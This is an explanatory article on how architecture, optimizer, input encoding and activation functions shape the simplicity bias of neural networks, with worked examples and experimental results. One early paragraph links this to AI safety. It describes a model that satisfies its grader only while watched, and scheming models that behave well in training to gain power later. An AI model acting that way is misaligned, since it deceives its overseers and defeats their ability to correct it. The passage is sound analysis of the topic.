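# How architecture and input encoding change the simplicity bias of neural networks, and what this does to AI safety arguments

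## What simplicity bias is and how it is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program called the optimizer compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples and changes the weights little by little until the two match. The architecture, which consists of the layers, the operations in them and the connections between them, stays fixed. Large networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so many different functions match the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Networks tend to learn functions that are simple in some sense, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Which functions count as simple depends on the network's design, and several arguments about the safety of advanced AI assume a particular kind of simplicity.

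Classical learning theory suggests that a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit the noise in its data and then predict badly on new cases, which statisticians call overfitting. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels in the image collection CIFAR10 with random ones, left the training settings unchanged, and found that the networks fit the random labels perfectly. A network trained on random labels can only guess on new images, yet the same architectures do well on new images when trained on the true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that this success therefore cannot be explained by a limit on which functions the networks can fit. Explicit regularizers, which engineers add to prevent overfitting, cannot explain it either, since test accuracy stays very good with all of them switched off.

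Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained small networks on functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs and 2^128 such functions. Once the outputs for 64 of the inputs are fixed, 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) still fit. A learner that picks among these at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, and poorly when it was very complex. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable because, according to the "no free lunch" theorems, all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target. A network that generalizes must therefore favor some functions over others, and the problems people give it must happen to have solutions of the kind it favors.

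### Where the bias comes from

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. Mingard and colleagues separate three ingredients: the architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data. The architecture determines how many settings of the weights produce each function. Experiments with random weights show that it has an effect even before training.

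Changing only the optimizer can change which patterns a network learns first. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a faster optimizer that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all the directions in it have equal size. In a simple linear network, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, and takes time proportional to 1/s to start learning a pattern of strength s. A simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first. The researchers then took images of handwritten digits and added one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. On test images where the two cues conflicted, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the shape of the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly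 followed the pixel. But Muon had the advantage when the pixel was brighter, so SGD is not the better choice in general.

Part of this difference depends on how many examples go into each update. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that Muon learns patterns in parallel when each update uses the whole data set, but that noise from small batches makes it learn the strongest patterns first again. Muon's rescaling discards the size of the gradient (the direction and rate at which the error changes). When the gradient is small relative to the noise, however, averaging over the noise makes the expected update roughly proportional to the gradient again. Batch noise does not always remove the difference, since it appeared in the digit experiment, which also used batches.

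The features a network learns depend on the amount of training data as well as its content. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total description length is the length of the rule plus the length of the data given that rule. A complex rule takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only when there is enough data. The theory predicts that networks learn simple shortcuts from small training sets and more complex features as the training set grows, and networks did this on a partly synthetic benchmark.

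Researchers disagree about how much the optimizer contributes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that SGD is not the fundamental source of generalization, because using plain gradient descent instead changes the error by a few percent at most. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, object to judging solutions mainly by accuracy on familiar data, because optimizers also change how a network represents what it has learned and how much it later forgets. The two positions are compatible. A different optimizer can completely change which cue a network relies on while changing its test error by only a few percent, because both cues give the same answer on ordinary test images.

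Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, care about this gap because training data rarely settle what a model will do in new situations. A model that has learned to help people and a model that has learned to satisfy whoever grades it may give the same answers throughout training and behave differently only later, when the grader is absent or easy to fool. Any prediction about which of these models training will produce is a claim about inductive bias. Some arguments for expecting scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later for a goal its developers did not intend, are claims about simplicity in particular.

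### Four measures

Fourier analysis represents a function as a sum of waves. Slowly varying functions need mostly low frequencies, and jagged ones need high frequencies too. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a network on a regular grid of inputs and computes the function's average frequency, Σ k·c(k) / Σ c(k), where c(k) is the size of the wave with frequency k. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) explains that for functions of bit strings, each wave checks whether a particular subset of the bits contains an even number of ones. The number of bits in the subset plays the role of the frequency.

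A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of input bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. Its average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all inputs. For functions that return one bit, average sensitivity is closely tied to the Fourier measure. If the outputs are written as +1 and −1 and the function is expanded into parities of subsets of the input bits, the average subset size, weighted by the squared coefficients, equals the average sensitivity.

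Compressibility measures are based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No general method can compute this length, so researchers estimate it with a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which builds a dictionary of the distinct patterns in a string. They first list a function's outputs in a fixed order, which gives a string of 128 bits for a seven-bit function. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, multiply the number of dictionary entries by log₂(n), where n is the length of the string, and average the counts from reading it forwards and backwards. (A string of identical bits gets log₂(n).) The estimate is known to fail for some strings, such as the digits of π, which a short program can print but which the compressor treats as random.

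Measuring a function's share of weight space requires no outside standard of simplicity. Researchers draw the weights at random many times and record how often each function appears. The resulting distribution is the random-weight prior, P(f). If a function has a large share, many different settings of the weights produce it. This measures how common a function is in a given architecture, but doesn't show whether common functions are also simple by the other measures.

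### The bound that links probability to complexity

Dingle and colleagues derived a bound for a wide class of maps from inputs to outputs, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the map from weights to functions:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) − b)

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function, for instance its Lempel-Ziv score. The bound follows from a coding argument. Given the map, a small program can run through all the inputs and tabulate how often each output occurs. A standard coding method then gives an output of probability P a code word of about 1 − log₂ P bits. The program and the code word together describe the output, so its shortest description cannot be much longer than −log₂ P bits. An output with a long shortest description must therefore have a low probability.

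The constants a and b account for what the argument does not determine, including the mismatch between true Kolmogorov complexity and the measure used to approximate it. They depend on the map and the complexity measure, but not on f. The slope a sets how fast the upper bound falls as complexity rises. Dingle and colleagues estimate it as log₂ of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity of any output, and it is usually within a factor of ten of 1. For RNA folding, one of the original test cases, a was 0.32, so ten extra bits of complexity lowered the bound about ninefold. The offset b shifts the whole bound up or down. It is zero by default, and a small sample is usually enough to determine it. Valle Pérez and colleagues write +b, which only reverses its sign.

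The map also has to be simple. Dingle and colleagues multiplied bit strings by a matrix of random entries and kept only the signs. Some outputs were far more common than others, but their frequency was unrelated to their complexity, because the matrix takes so many bits to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that ordinary architectures meet this condition, since a short program can load the weights and evaluate the network.

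The formula gives only an upper bound on how often a function appears under random weights. A function that appears often must be simple, but a simple function can still be very rare, because its probability can be far below the bound. Complex functions can also dominate as a group even though each one is rare, since their number roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. Because a and b do not vary with f, the bound does not show which simple functions a given architecture favours.

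### Three functions on three bits

Three input bits give eight possible inputs, few enough to check a function's sensitivity by hand. Parity returns 1 when the number of ones is even. Majority returns 1 when ones outnumber zeros. "Copy the first bit" returns the first bit regardless of the other two.

| Function | Outputs for 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | Sensitivity at each input | Average |
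|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 |
| Majority | 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 | 0 2 2 2 2 2 2 0 | 1.5 |
| Copy the first bit | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so every input scores 3. For majority, no single flip changes the result at 000 or 111, so both score 0. At 110, flipping either 1 changes the result but flipping the 0 does not, so it scores 2, as do the other five mixed inputs. The average is therefore 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5. The Fourier expansion of majority consists of the three single bits and the parity of all three, each with a squared coefficient of ¼, which gives the same average, ¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 1.5.

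On longer inputs, the measures start to give conflicting results. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, but its Kolmogorov complexity is very low because a one-line program computes it for any input length. A less obvious conflict arises in the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models.

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or, in these toy tasks, single bits. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a positional encoding, a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In each layer, several attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from every vector and compares the query at one position with the keys at all the others. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted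 average of the values. A small fully connected network, the multilayer perceptron, then processes the result at each position separately. A residual connection adds the layer's input back to its output, and layer normalization rescales the numbers to a standard mean and variance. A read-out turns the final vector into an answer.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a transformer's weight space different functions occupy as inputs grow longer. Average sensitivity ranks "copy the first bit" as simpler than majority, because it stays at 1 for copying and grows with the square root of the input length for majority. But the paper proves that, for long enough inputs, the weights that compute copying have zero volume in its model of a transformer. This is because a randomly initialized transformer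 almost surely has many inputs on which hardly any single-bit flip changes the output. Copying has no input on which no flip changes the output, while majority has exponentially many. In experiments, transformers learned majority reliably, and the researchers conjecture that it occupies a positive share of the weight space.

Such reversals are easy to miss in aggregate data. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several complexity measures on functions from random networks and found that all of them correlate, though they differ in which regularities they detect. Teney and colleagues also found close correlations. But safety arguments are usually about particular functions, and the choice of measure may matter a great deal for these even if it matters little for a typical function.

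### Before training and during training

The phrase "simplicity bias" covers two phenomena. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses it for a preference that exists even before training, which the random-weight prior measures. Other work concerns the order in which networks learn. Spectral bias, for example, is the tendency to learn the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, and it appears only during training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) also treats simplicity as something that develops over training rather than as a fixed property of the architecture.

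To test how well the random-weight prior predicts the result of training, Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a small network many times on 118 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and counted how often it arrived at each function. The counts agreed closely, with some scatter, with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the same data would give each function. The agreement was significantly worse when they assumed a narrower spread of random weights, and they had to use variants of the usual optimizer because plain SGD did not reach zero error on the task. Results with Muon are harder to explain with the prior, because replacing SGD with Muon does not change the prior but did change which cue the trained network followed in the digit experiment.

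## Input encodings: Fourier features, patches and tokens

Engineers can weaken or even reverse a network's spectral bias by encoding the same input data differently, without changing the later layers.

### How researchers found spectral bias

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network on 200 points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They then shifted the trained weights in random directions. The high-frequency parts of the learned function broke down much sooner than the low-frequency ones, which suggests that the weights that produce high frequencies occupy a small part of weight space. If so, spectral bias and the random-weight prior may partly have the same cause.

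One experiment tested for the effect in real data by adding waves to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency waves hurt the network's performance on clean validation data, but high-frequency waves barely affected its best score, because the network learned the true labels before the noise.

In *Frequency Principle*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), some of whom had noticed the same pattern independently, studied it in image classifiers, including the large network VGG16. A full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixel values takes too much computation, so they measured frequencies along one direction through the data and, in a separate test, compared smoothed versions of the target and the network's output. In both tests the low-frequency error fell first. "Frequency" here means how fast the output changes as the pixel values change, not how fine the detail is within an image.

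Xu and colleagues also offered an explanation for why networks generalize badly on parity, the function with the highest possible sensitivity. They trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs. Parity consists entirely of high frequencies, but a small sample of it contains accidental low-frequency patterns, an effect called aliasing. The network learns these patterns first, so it matches the training examples and fails on the other inputs.

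### Why low frequencies come first

The standard explanation uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. Let f(x) be the network's output and θ its weights. A step of gradient descent on an input x′ moves the weights along the gradient ∂f(x′)/∂θ, by an amount proportional to the error at x′. The output at another input x then changes in proportion to

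k(x, x′) = ⟨∂f(x)/∂θ, ∂f(x′)/∂θ⟩

where the brackets stand for the dot product. In a very wide network with a small learning rate η, this kernel stays almost constant during training. Let K be the table of its values for all pairs of training inputs, and e(t) the list of errors after t steps. If training minimizes the squared error, each step changes the errors by −ηK·e(t), which gives

e(t) ≈ exp(−ηKt) · e(0)

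The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the training set that shrink independently of one another. For pattern i, with eigenvalue λ_i, the formula becomes

e_i(t) ≈ exp(−ηλ_i t) · e_i(0)

Suppose η is 0.1. The error in a pattern with λ = 1 shrinks to 1% of its initial size in about 46 steps, because ln(100)/0.1 ≈ 46. A pattern with λ = 0.01 needs about 4,600 steps. More than 95% of its error remains at step 46, so if training stopped there, the network would have learned the first pattern and almost nothing of the second.

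High frequencies have small eigenvalues because multiplying by K replaces the error at each input with a weighted sum of the errors around it. A slow wave has nearly the same value at neighboring inputs, so the terms in the sum add up, whereas the peaks and troughs of a fast wave cancel.

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer network with inputs spread evenly around a circle. In this case the error patterns are sines and cosines, and their eigenvalues fall as 1/k² for frequency k, so learning time should grow as k². In experiments, learning time grew as k to a power between 1.9 and 2.2, even in a residual network with ten hidden layers. The rule describes the trend better than it predicts exact times. In one demonstration, a network fitted a wave of frequency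 4 after 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 passes to also fit a wave of frequency 14. That is about 440 times as many, whereas k² predicts about 12 times as many.

The same calculation showed that bias terms affect which frequencies a network can learn. A bias term is an adjustable constant added to the input of each unit, and is unrelated to inductive bias. Most networks have them, but earlier theoretical work had left them out, assuming this was harmless. Basri and colleagues proved that without them, a two-layer network with inputs on the circle cannot represent any odd frequency from 3 upwards. It can learn cos(4θ) but not the lower-frequency cos(3θ). A low-frequency function is therefore not necessarily easy for a given architecture to learn.

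### Fourier features

Rahaman and colleagues had already shown that the geometry of the inputs affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. They defined a signal along a closed curve in the plane and gave the network the two coordinates of each point. When they bent the curve from a circle into a flower, the network learned the high frequencies of the same signal more easily, and adding petals strengthened the effect. The coordinates of a point swing back and forth as it moves around the petals, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

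Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, applied this principle to networks that take a position, such as the coordinates of a pixel, and return the color there. Given raw coordinates, such networks produce blurred images. Earlier systems for reconstructing 3D scenes had avoided the blur by feeding in sines and cosines of the position, a trick that their designers had found by experiment. Tancik and colleagues explained why it works and made it adjustable. Their mapping replaces the position v with

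γ(v) = [cos(2πBv), sin(2πBv)]

Each row of the matrix B is a frequency. Its entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and they stay fixed during training. Because cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), the dot product of two mapped positions is

γ(v₁) · γ(v₂) = Σ_j cos(2π b_j · (v₁ − v₂))

where b_j is row j of B. All mapped positions have the same length, since cos² + sin² = 1, and for inputs of equal length the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on their dot product. The kernel of the whole system therefore depends only on the displacement v₁ − v₂, a property called stationarity. A network with raw coordinates lacks it. In one test, such a network fitted a bump at the origin but struggled with the same bump elsewhere, while a network with even a single Fourier frequency fitted both equally well.

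The spread σ determines how far each training point's influence reaches. With many random frequencies, the average cosine at distance d is close to exp(−2π²σ²d²). For σ = 1, this falls to 37% at a distance of 0.225, about 115 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide. For σ = 10, it falls to 37% within 12 pixels. The network's kernel then reshapes this curve. A narrower kernel averages errors over a shorter distance, so fast waves cancel less and keep larger eigenvalues.

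If σ is too small, the network learns only the low frequencies and the image stays blurred. If σ is too large, the network fits the training pixels but fills the gaps between them with noise. The researchers drew frequencies from four families of distributions and found that the test error depended on the distribution's spread and hardly at all on its shape.

For their main image test, they trained a separate network on a quarter of each picture's pixels and tested it on another quarter. They chose σ using 16 images of each type and reported results on 16 others. The scores below are average peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. An increase of 10 decibels means the mean squared error falls to a tenth.

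| Input to the network | Natural images | Images of text |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 19.32 | 18.40 |
| One frequency per axis | 21.71 | 20.48 |
| Many frequencies, along the axes only | 24.95 | 27.57 |
| Many random frequencies, in all directions | 25.57 | 30.47 |

Random Fourier features reduced the squared error roughly fourfold on natural images and sixteenfold on images of text. The best σ was 10 for natural images and 14 for text, which has more sharp edges. On natural images, the advantage of random frequencies over axis-aligned ones is small compared with the variation between images (a standard deviation of about 4 decibels). But in a test with simple striped patterns, the axis-aligned version did clearly worse on diagonal stripes. An encoding can thus favor particular directions as well as particular frequencies.

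Tancik and colleagues also tried training the frequencies together with the weights. This did not improve results, because the frequencies barely changed. At least in this setting, gradient descent did not correct a poor choice of encoding.

### Learning high frequencies first

With a large enough spread σ, the usual order of learning reverses. Wang, Wang and Perdikaris (2020), in *On the eigenvector bias of Fourier feature networks*, trained two networks on sin(2πx) + sin(20πx). The network with σ = 1 learned the slow wave first, and the one with σ = 10 learned the fast wave first. (Their mapping omits the factor 2π, so their 10 corresponds to about 1.6 on the scale of Tancik and colleagues.) They concluded that spectral bias is an "eigenvector bias". In their account, a network first learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues in its kernel, which for ordinary networks on raw coordinates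 are the slow ones.

The reversal can make a network generalize worse. A network with σ = 10, trained on just 20 points from the smooth function sin(πx) + sin(2πx), matched all 20 almost perfectly but oscillated rapidly between them. A network with a different encoding would probably have found a smooth function that fit the same points. In this experiment, the encoding determined how the network generalized as well as how fast it learned.

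Since a single spread favors a single band of frequencies, Wang and colleagues ran several encodings with different spreads in parallel and combined the results. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) used an attention mechanism to reweight the Fourier features separately for each position, so a network can use high frequencies in a textured region and low ones in a plain region. On four photographs, the better of their two versions beat a network with the same features but no attention by 2.1 to 4.5 decibels.

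The training objective can also change the order in which a network learns frequencies. Feng and colleagues kept the network, its encoding and its starting weights fixed and trained it to represent a sum of waves with frequencies 1, 6 and 36. The network learned the frequency-36 wave last when they penalized the difference from the correct values, but first when they penalized violations of the differential equation that the function solves. That equation contains a second derivative, which multiplies a wave of frequency k by a factor proportional to k². The penalty squares this, so an error at frequency 36 counts 36⁴ (about 1.7 million) times as much as an equal error at frequency 1. Such reversals seem uncommon. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, reviewed methods for solving differential equations and concluded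 that networks trained on these objectives generally still learn low frequencies first.

### Where the kernel theory stops applying

The exponential formula assumes that the kernel stays the same throughout training. This holds in lazy training, where the weights hardly move. A network that learns features changes its internal representation of the data, and its kernel changes too. A pattern with a small eigenvalue at the start may have a large one later, so the initial kernel no longer determines the order in which the network learns patterns. Basri and colleagues found that their predictions fitted real but simple networks, but left open whether the theory applies to large practical systems.

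Wang and colleagues found that the assumption can fail even in a small network. With σ = 10, which suited their target, the eigenvalues stayed nearly constant, but with σ = 1 they shifted during training and the weights moved much further. The theory may therefore be least accurate when the encoding suits the task badly, which is when a prediction would be most useful. Tancik and colleagues also note that the approximation holds only for SGD, whereas they trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

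Lazzari and Liu (2023), in *Understanding the Spectral Bias of Coordinate Based MLPs Via Training Dynamics*, argue that the NTK does not capture what real networks do, and propose a different mechanism. They studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a single linear function in each. With raw coordinates, many neighboring pixels fall into the same region. If one should be brighter and the next darker, their gradients pull the shared weights in opposite directions and learning slows down. Sine-and-cosine encodings spread the pixels out until each has its own region. In both accounts, the encoding helps because it makes neighboring inputs more distinct. The accounts differ on whether a kernel fixed at the start can describe the training that follows.

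### Patches and numerical tokens

Fourier features suit inputs with only a few dimensions, because the number of frequencies in a dense set grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and an image classifier receives thousands of pixel values. Spectral bias also occurs in networks with high-dimensional inputs. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) reports it in modern classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet collection. Changes that improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies close to the examples of each class. Lowering frequencies everywhere would therefore be the wrong goal for an image classifier.

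Evidence on encodings in large pretrained models comes from forecasting. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied transformers trained on many series of measurements to forecast new ones. Most of these models divide a series into patches, which are groups of consecutive values, and convert each patch into a vector. The researchers compared two versions of the model Chronos-Bolt, one with patches of 16 values and one with patches of a single value. On signals that combined a slow and a fast wave, the version with 16-value patches largely missed the fast wave, while the other reproduced it.

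The researchers proved that, with random initial weights, long patches containing different frequencies end up in nearly separate parts of the model's internal space. The proof doesn't determine which frequencies the model will favor. They suggest that this depends on the data, because the main structure of most series changes slowly and the attention layers adapt to it. The resulting bias can be useful. When the researchers added many outliers to a smooth wave, long patches gave better forecasts because they filtered out the outliers.

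The original Chronos model encodes numbers much as a language model encodes words. It rounds each value to one of a fixed set of bins and gives each bin its own vector, which starts out random. The encoding doesn't indicate that 5.1 is next to 5.2, so the model has to learn the order of the numbers from data, and it learns it imperfectly. Chronos-Bolt instead passes each value through a small network, which automatically gives similar numbers similar vectors.

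Yu and colleagues found that neighboring values are further apart in Chronos's internal space. Its attention concentrates on a few closely matching points, which makes it good at copying an earlier stretch of a series. It also picks up small fluctuations on top of large swings, which Chronos-Bolt and two other models with continuous encodings increasingly miss as the difference in scale grows. This helps Chronos on chaotic systems, although it does not lead on many standard benchmarks. Chronos also trains with a different objective, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the encoding. The distances between the vectors are more direct evidence of that effect than the forecasts are.

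### Text tokens and the meaning of "simple"

Language models also start with random token vectors and must learn what different tokens have in common. The way a tokenizer splits text therefore affects how many separate facts a model must learn to apply a rule. To tell whether a number is even, a model that reads single digits needs to know which of ten tokens are even. If the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the right, the last group of a long number can be any of 1,000 tokens, and the model has to learn the answer for each one or discover a feature they share. Spelling raises the same problem, since a whole-word token doesn't show its letters. A large model may still learn such rules quickly, because common tokens appear very often in its training data.

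For bit strings, we can calculate exactly how an encoding affects simplicity. Suppose we replace each bit of a three-bit string with the parity of all the bits up to and including it, so that 1 stands for an odd number of ones. The string 110 becomes 100. No information is lost, because the original string can be recovered from the new one. But the parity of the original string now depends only on the last bit, so its average sensitivity falls from 3 to 1. Copying the original second bit now requires comparing two bits, so the sensitivity of that function rises from 1 to 2. By this measure, copying was simpler than parity before the change of encoding and is more complex after it. A prediction that a network will learn the less sensitive of two rules is therefore incomplete unless it includes the input encoding.

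## Activation functions, depth and residual connections

The layers that process an encoded input also favor some functions over others. Which functions they favor depends heavily on the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. ReLU outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive ones unchanged. GELU and Swish are smoothed versions of ReLU. Tanh is S-shaped and levels off at −1 and 1. A few specialized networks use a sine wave or a bell-shaped Gaussian curve instead.

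### The complexity of untrained networks

Teney and colleagues separated the effect of architectural components from the effect of training by studying networks with random weights. They evaluated fully connected networks with two inputs and one output on a 64 × 64 grid and treated each network's outputs as a grayscale image. They then measured the image's average frequency, its Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the average order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it.

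Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions by these measures, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with both. The researchers then varied other components:

| Component | Effect on complexity | Details |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU, Swish | Lower | Depth and weight size have no effect with ReLU and a slight one with the smooth versions |
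| Tanh, Gaussian, sine | Higher | The effect grows with depth and weight size |
| More layers, larger weights | Higher | ReLU networks are the exception |
| Residual connections | Lower | Complexity stays near the minimum for every activation function and depth |
| Layer normalization | Lower | It removes the effect of weight size |
| Multiplying internal signals, as in gating and attention | Higher | This happens even with ReLU |
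| Width, size of bias terms | None | |

Ignoring bias terms, doubling every weight in a ReLU network multiplies its output by a constant but doesn't change the function's shape, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Tanh is almost a straight line for small inputs, but large weights turn it into a sudden jump, which contains high frequencies, and further layers add more jumps. In a sine unit, larger weights raise the frequency directly. Residual connections carry a layer's input past its activation function, so nonlinearity compounds much less across layers.

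Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It has one hidden layer of sine units, each with a fixed frequency, and training adjusts only the height and phase of the waves. With random weights, all frequencies are equally strong and the output looks like white noise. After training by gradient descent on 40% of the pixels of a photograph, the network reproduced those pixels perfectly, but its values for the other pixels looked random. The kernel theory suggests that this happens because the cosines of equally weighted frequencies cancel at any distance other than zero, so a training step on one pixel has almost no effect on the others.

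To test transformers, the researchers gave the GPT-2 architecture 1,000 different sets of random weights, without any training. They started each model with one random token and had it generate 100 more, always choosing the most probable next token. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's GELU units with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Complexity also rose with the scaling factor in the normalization layers, and greater depth magnified the differences between activation functions. This is indirect evidence about the functions the models compute, because the test measures how repetitive the generated text is, and a model that takes its own output as input can easily start repeating itself.

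### What carries over to trained networks

Teney and colleagues next trained networks on a task with an adjustable frequency. The inputs were lists of integers from 0 to 15. The label was 1 if the sum, divided by M, left a remainder of at most M/2, and 0 otherwise. A smaller M makes the label change more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved only the M = 10 version. With M = 7 and M = 4, they fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs.

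The researchers then tried tanh, Gaussian and sine units and multiplied the input to each unit by a constant, which has the same effect as using larger weights. Some of these networks solved all three versions, and the best constant was larger for the faster-changing versions. Networks with other activation functions failed at every setting. A network whose preferred complexity matches the task can therefore still generalize badly, because a single number for complexity leaves out most of the differences between activation functions.

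The same constant also affected which of two cues a network used. Each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a strip of uniform brightness, called the color. The target value was proportional to the digit, and the color matched the target in 97% of the images. When the constant was small, tanh, Gaussian and sine networks relied on the color. They learned the digit best when the constant was intermediate and less well when it was larger. The data and the optimizer stayed the same, so the difference came from the design of the units.

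### Tasks where a bias towards simplicity hurts

If activation functions control the simplicity bias, researchers can search for better ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) represented an activation function as a chain of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the points to reduce the error on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights so that the learned function would also work in later training runs. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

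On four standard image classification datasets, the search barely improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a function very similar to GELU, which engineers had already adopted. The researchers conclude that the field has tuned its components to this kind of task by trial and error.

Other tasks gave different results. When networks had to output the class of an image as a number (so that a picture of a 7 should give 7.0), the learned functions clearly beat ReLU, and more complex networks were more accurate. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in the input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied between datasets, and ReLU was already close to it on some.

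Networks trained on arithmetic tasks often show grokking, in which they fit the training data early and generalize only much later. On addition modulo 27, a learned activation function made networks generalize about ten times sooner and practically eliminated the delay. Networks using a single function learned on 22 such tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU networks. Some of the networks with learned functions got worse again with further training, but the ReLU networks did not.

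The researchers also joined pictures of digits to harder-to-classify pictures of objects, so that either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the object was informative. Networks with an activation function learned for the objects relied on the objects more, but with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits. Finding that function also required validation data in which only the objects predicted the label, which a developer could not have built without knowing which cue was the right one.

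These experiments all used small fully connected networks, and learned non-linearities may give different results in transformers. Teney, Jiang and colleagues speculate that a transformer's token vectors already play a similar role, because they allow an arbitrarily complex first step before layers that favor simplicity.

### Why depth has opposite effects

Random tanh networks become more complex with depth, but Huh and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, found that deeper networks tend toward solutions of lower rank. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a layer's output varies, and a low-rank solution is simple in that it uses few of them. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites two other papers that found a low-rank bias in deep networks.

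The two findings are compatible because rank and frequency measure different things. The function sin(50x₁) depends on one direction in the input, so a single hidden feature can represent it, but it oscillates rapidly. A layer that copies all its inputs has full rank but does not oscillate.

Suppose each layer of a network without activation functions preserves one direction and shrinks another to 80% of its size. After 20 layers, the second has shrunk to about 1% (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012), so the network has almost reduced its input to one dimension. It still computes a linear function, and adding layers cannot make that function more jagged. Most proofs of a low-rank bias concern linear networks, and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes the work on non-linear networks as sparse.

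For non-linear networks, the effect of depth on sensitivity depends on the activation function and the size of the weights. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, analyzed very wide random networks with a formula that tracks how similar two inputs remain as they pass through the layers. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For a ReLU layer without bias terms, the new value is

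c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c·(π − arccos c)] / π

This formula does not depend on the size of the weights, and c′ is larger than c unless c is already 1. Each ReLU layer therefore makes inputs more alike, and a deep random ReLU network will usually give similar inputs the same answer. S-shaped functions with large weights instead push similar inputs further apart at each layer, which physicists call the chaotic regime. In the ordered regime, with small weights, the differences do not grow.

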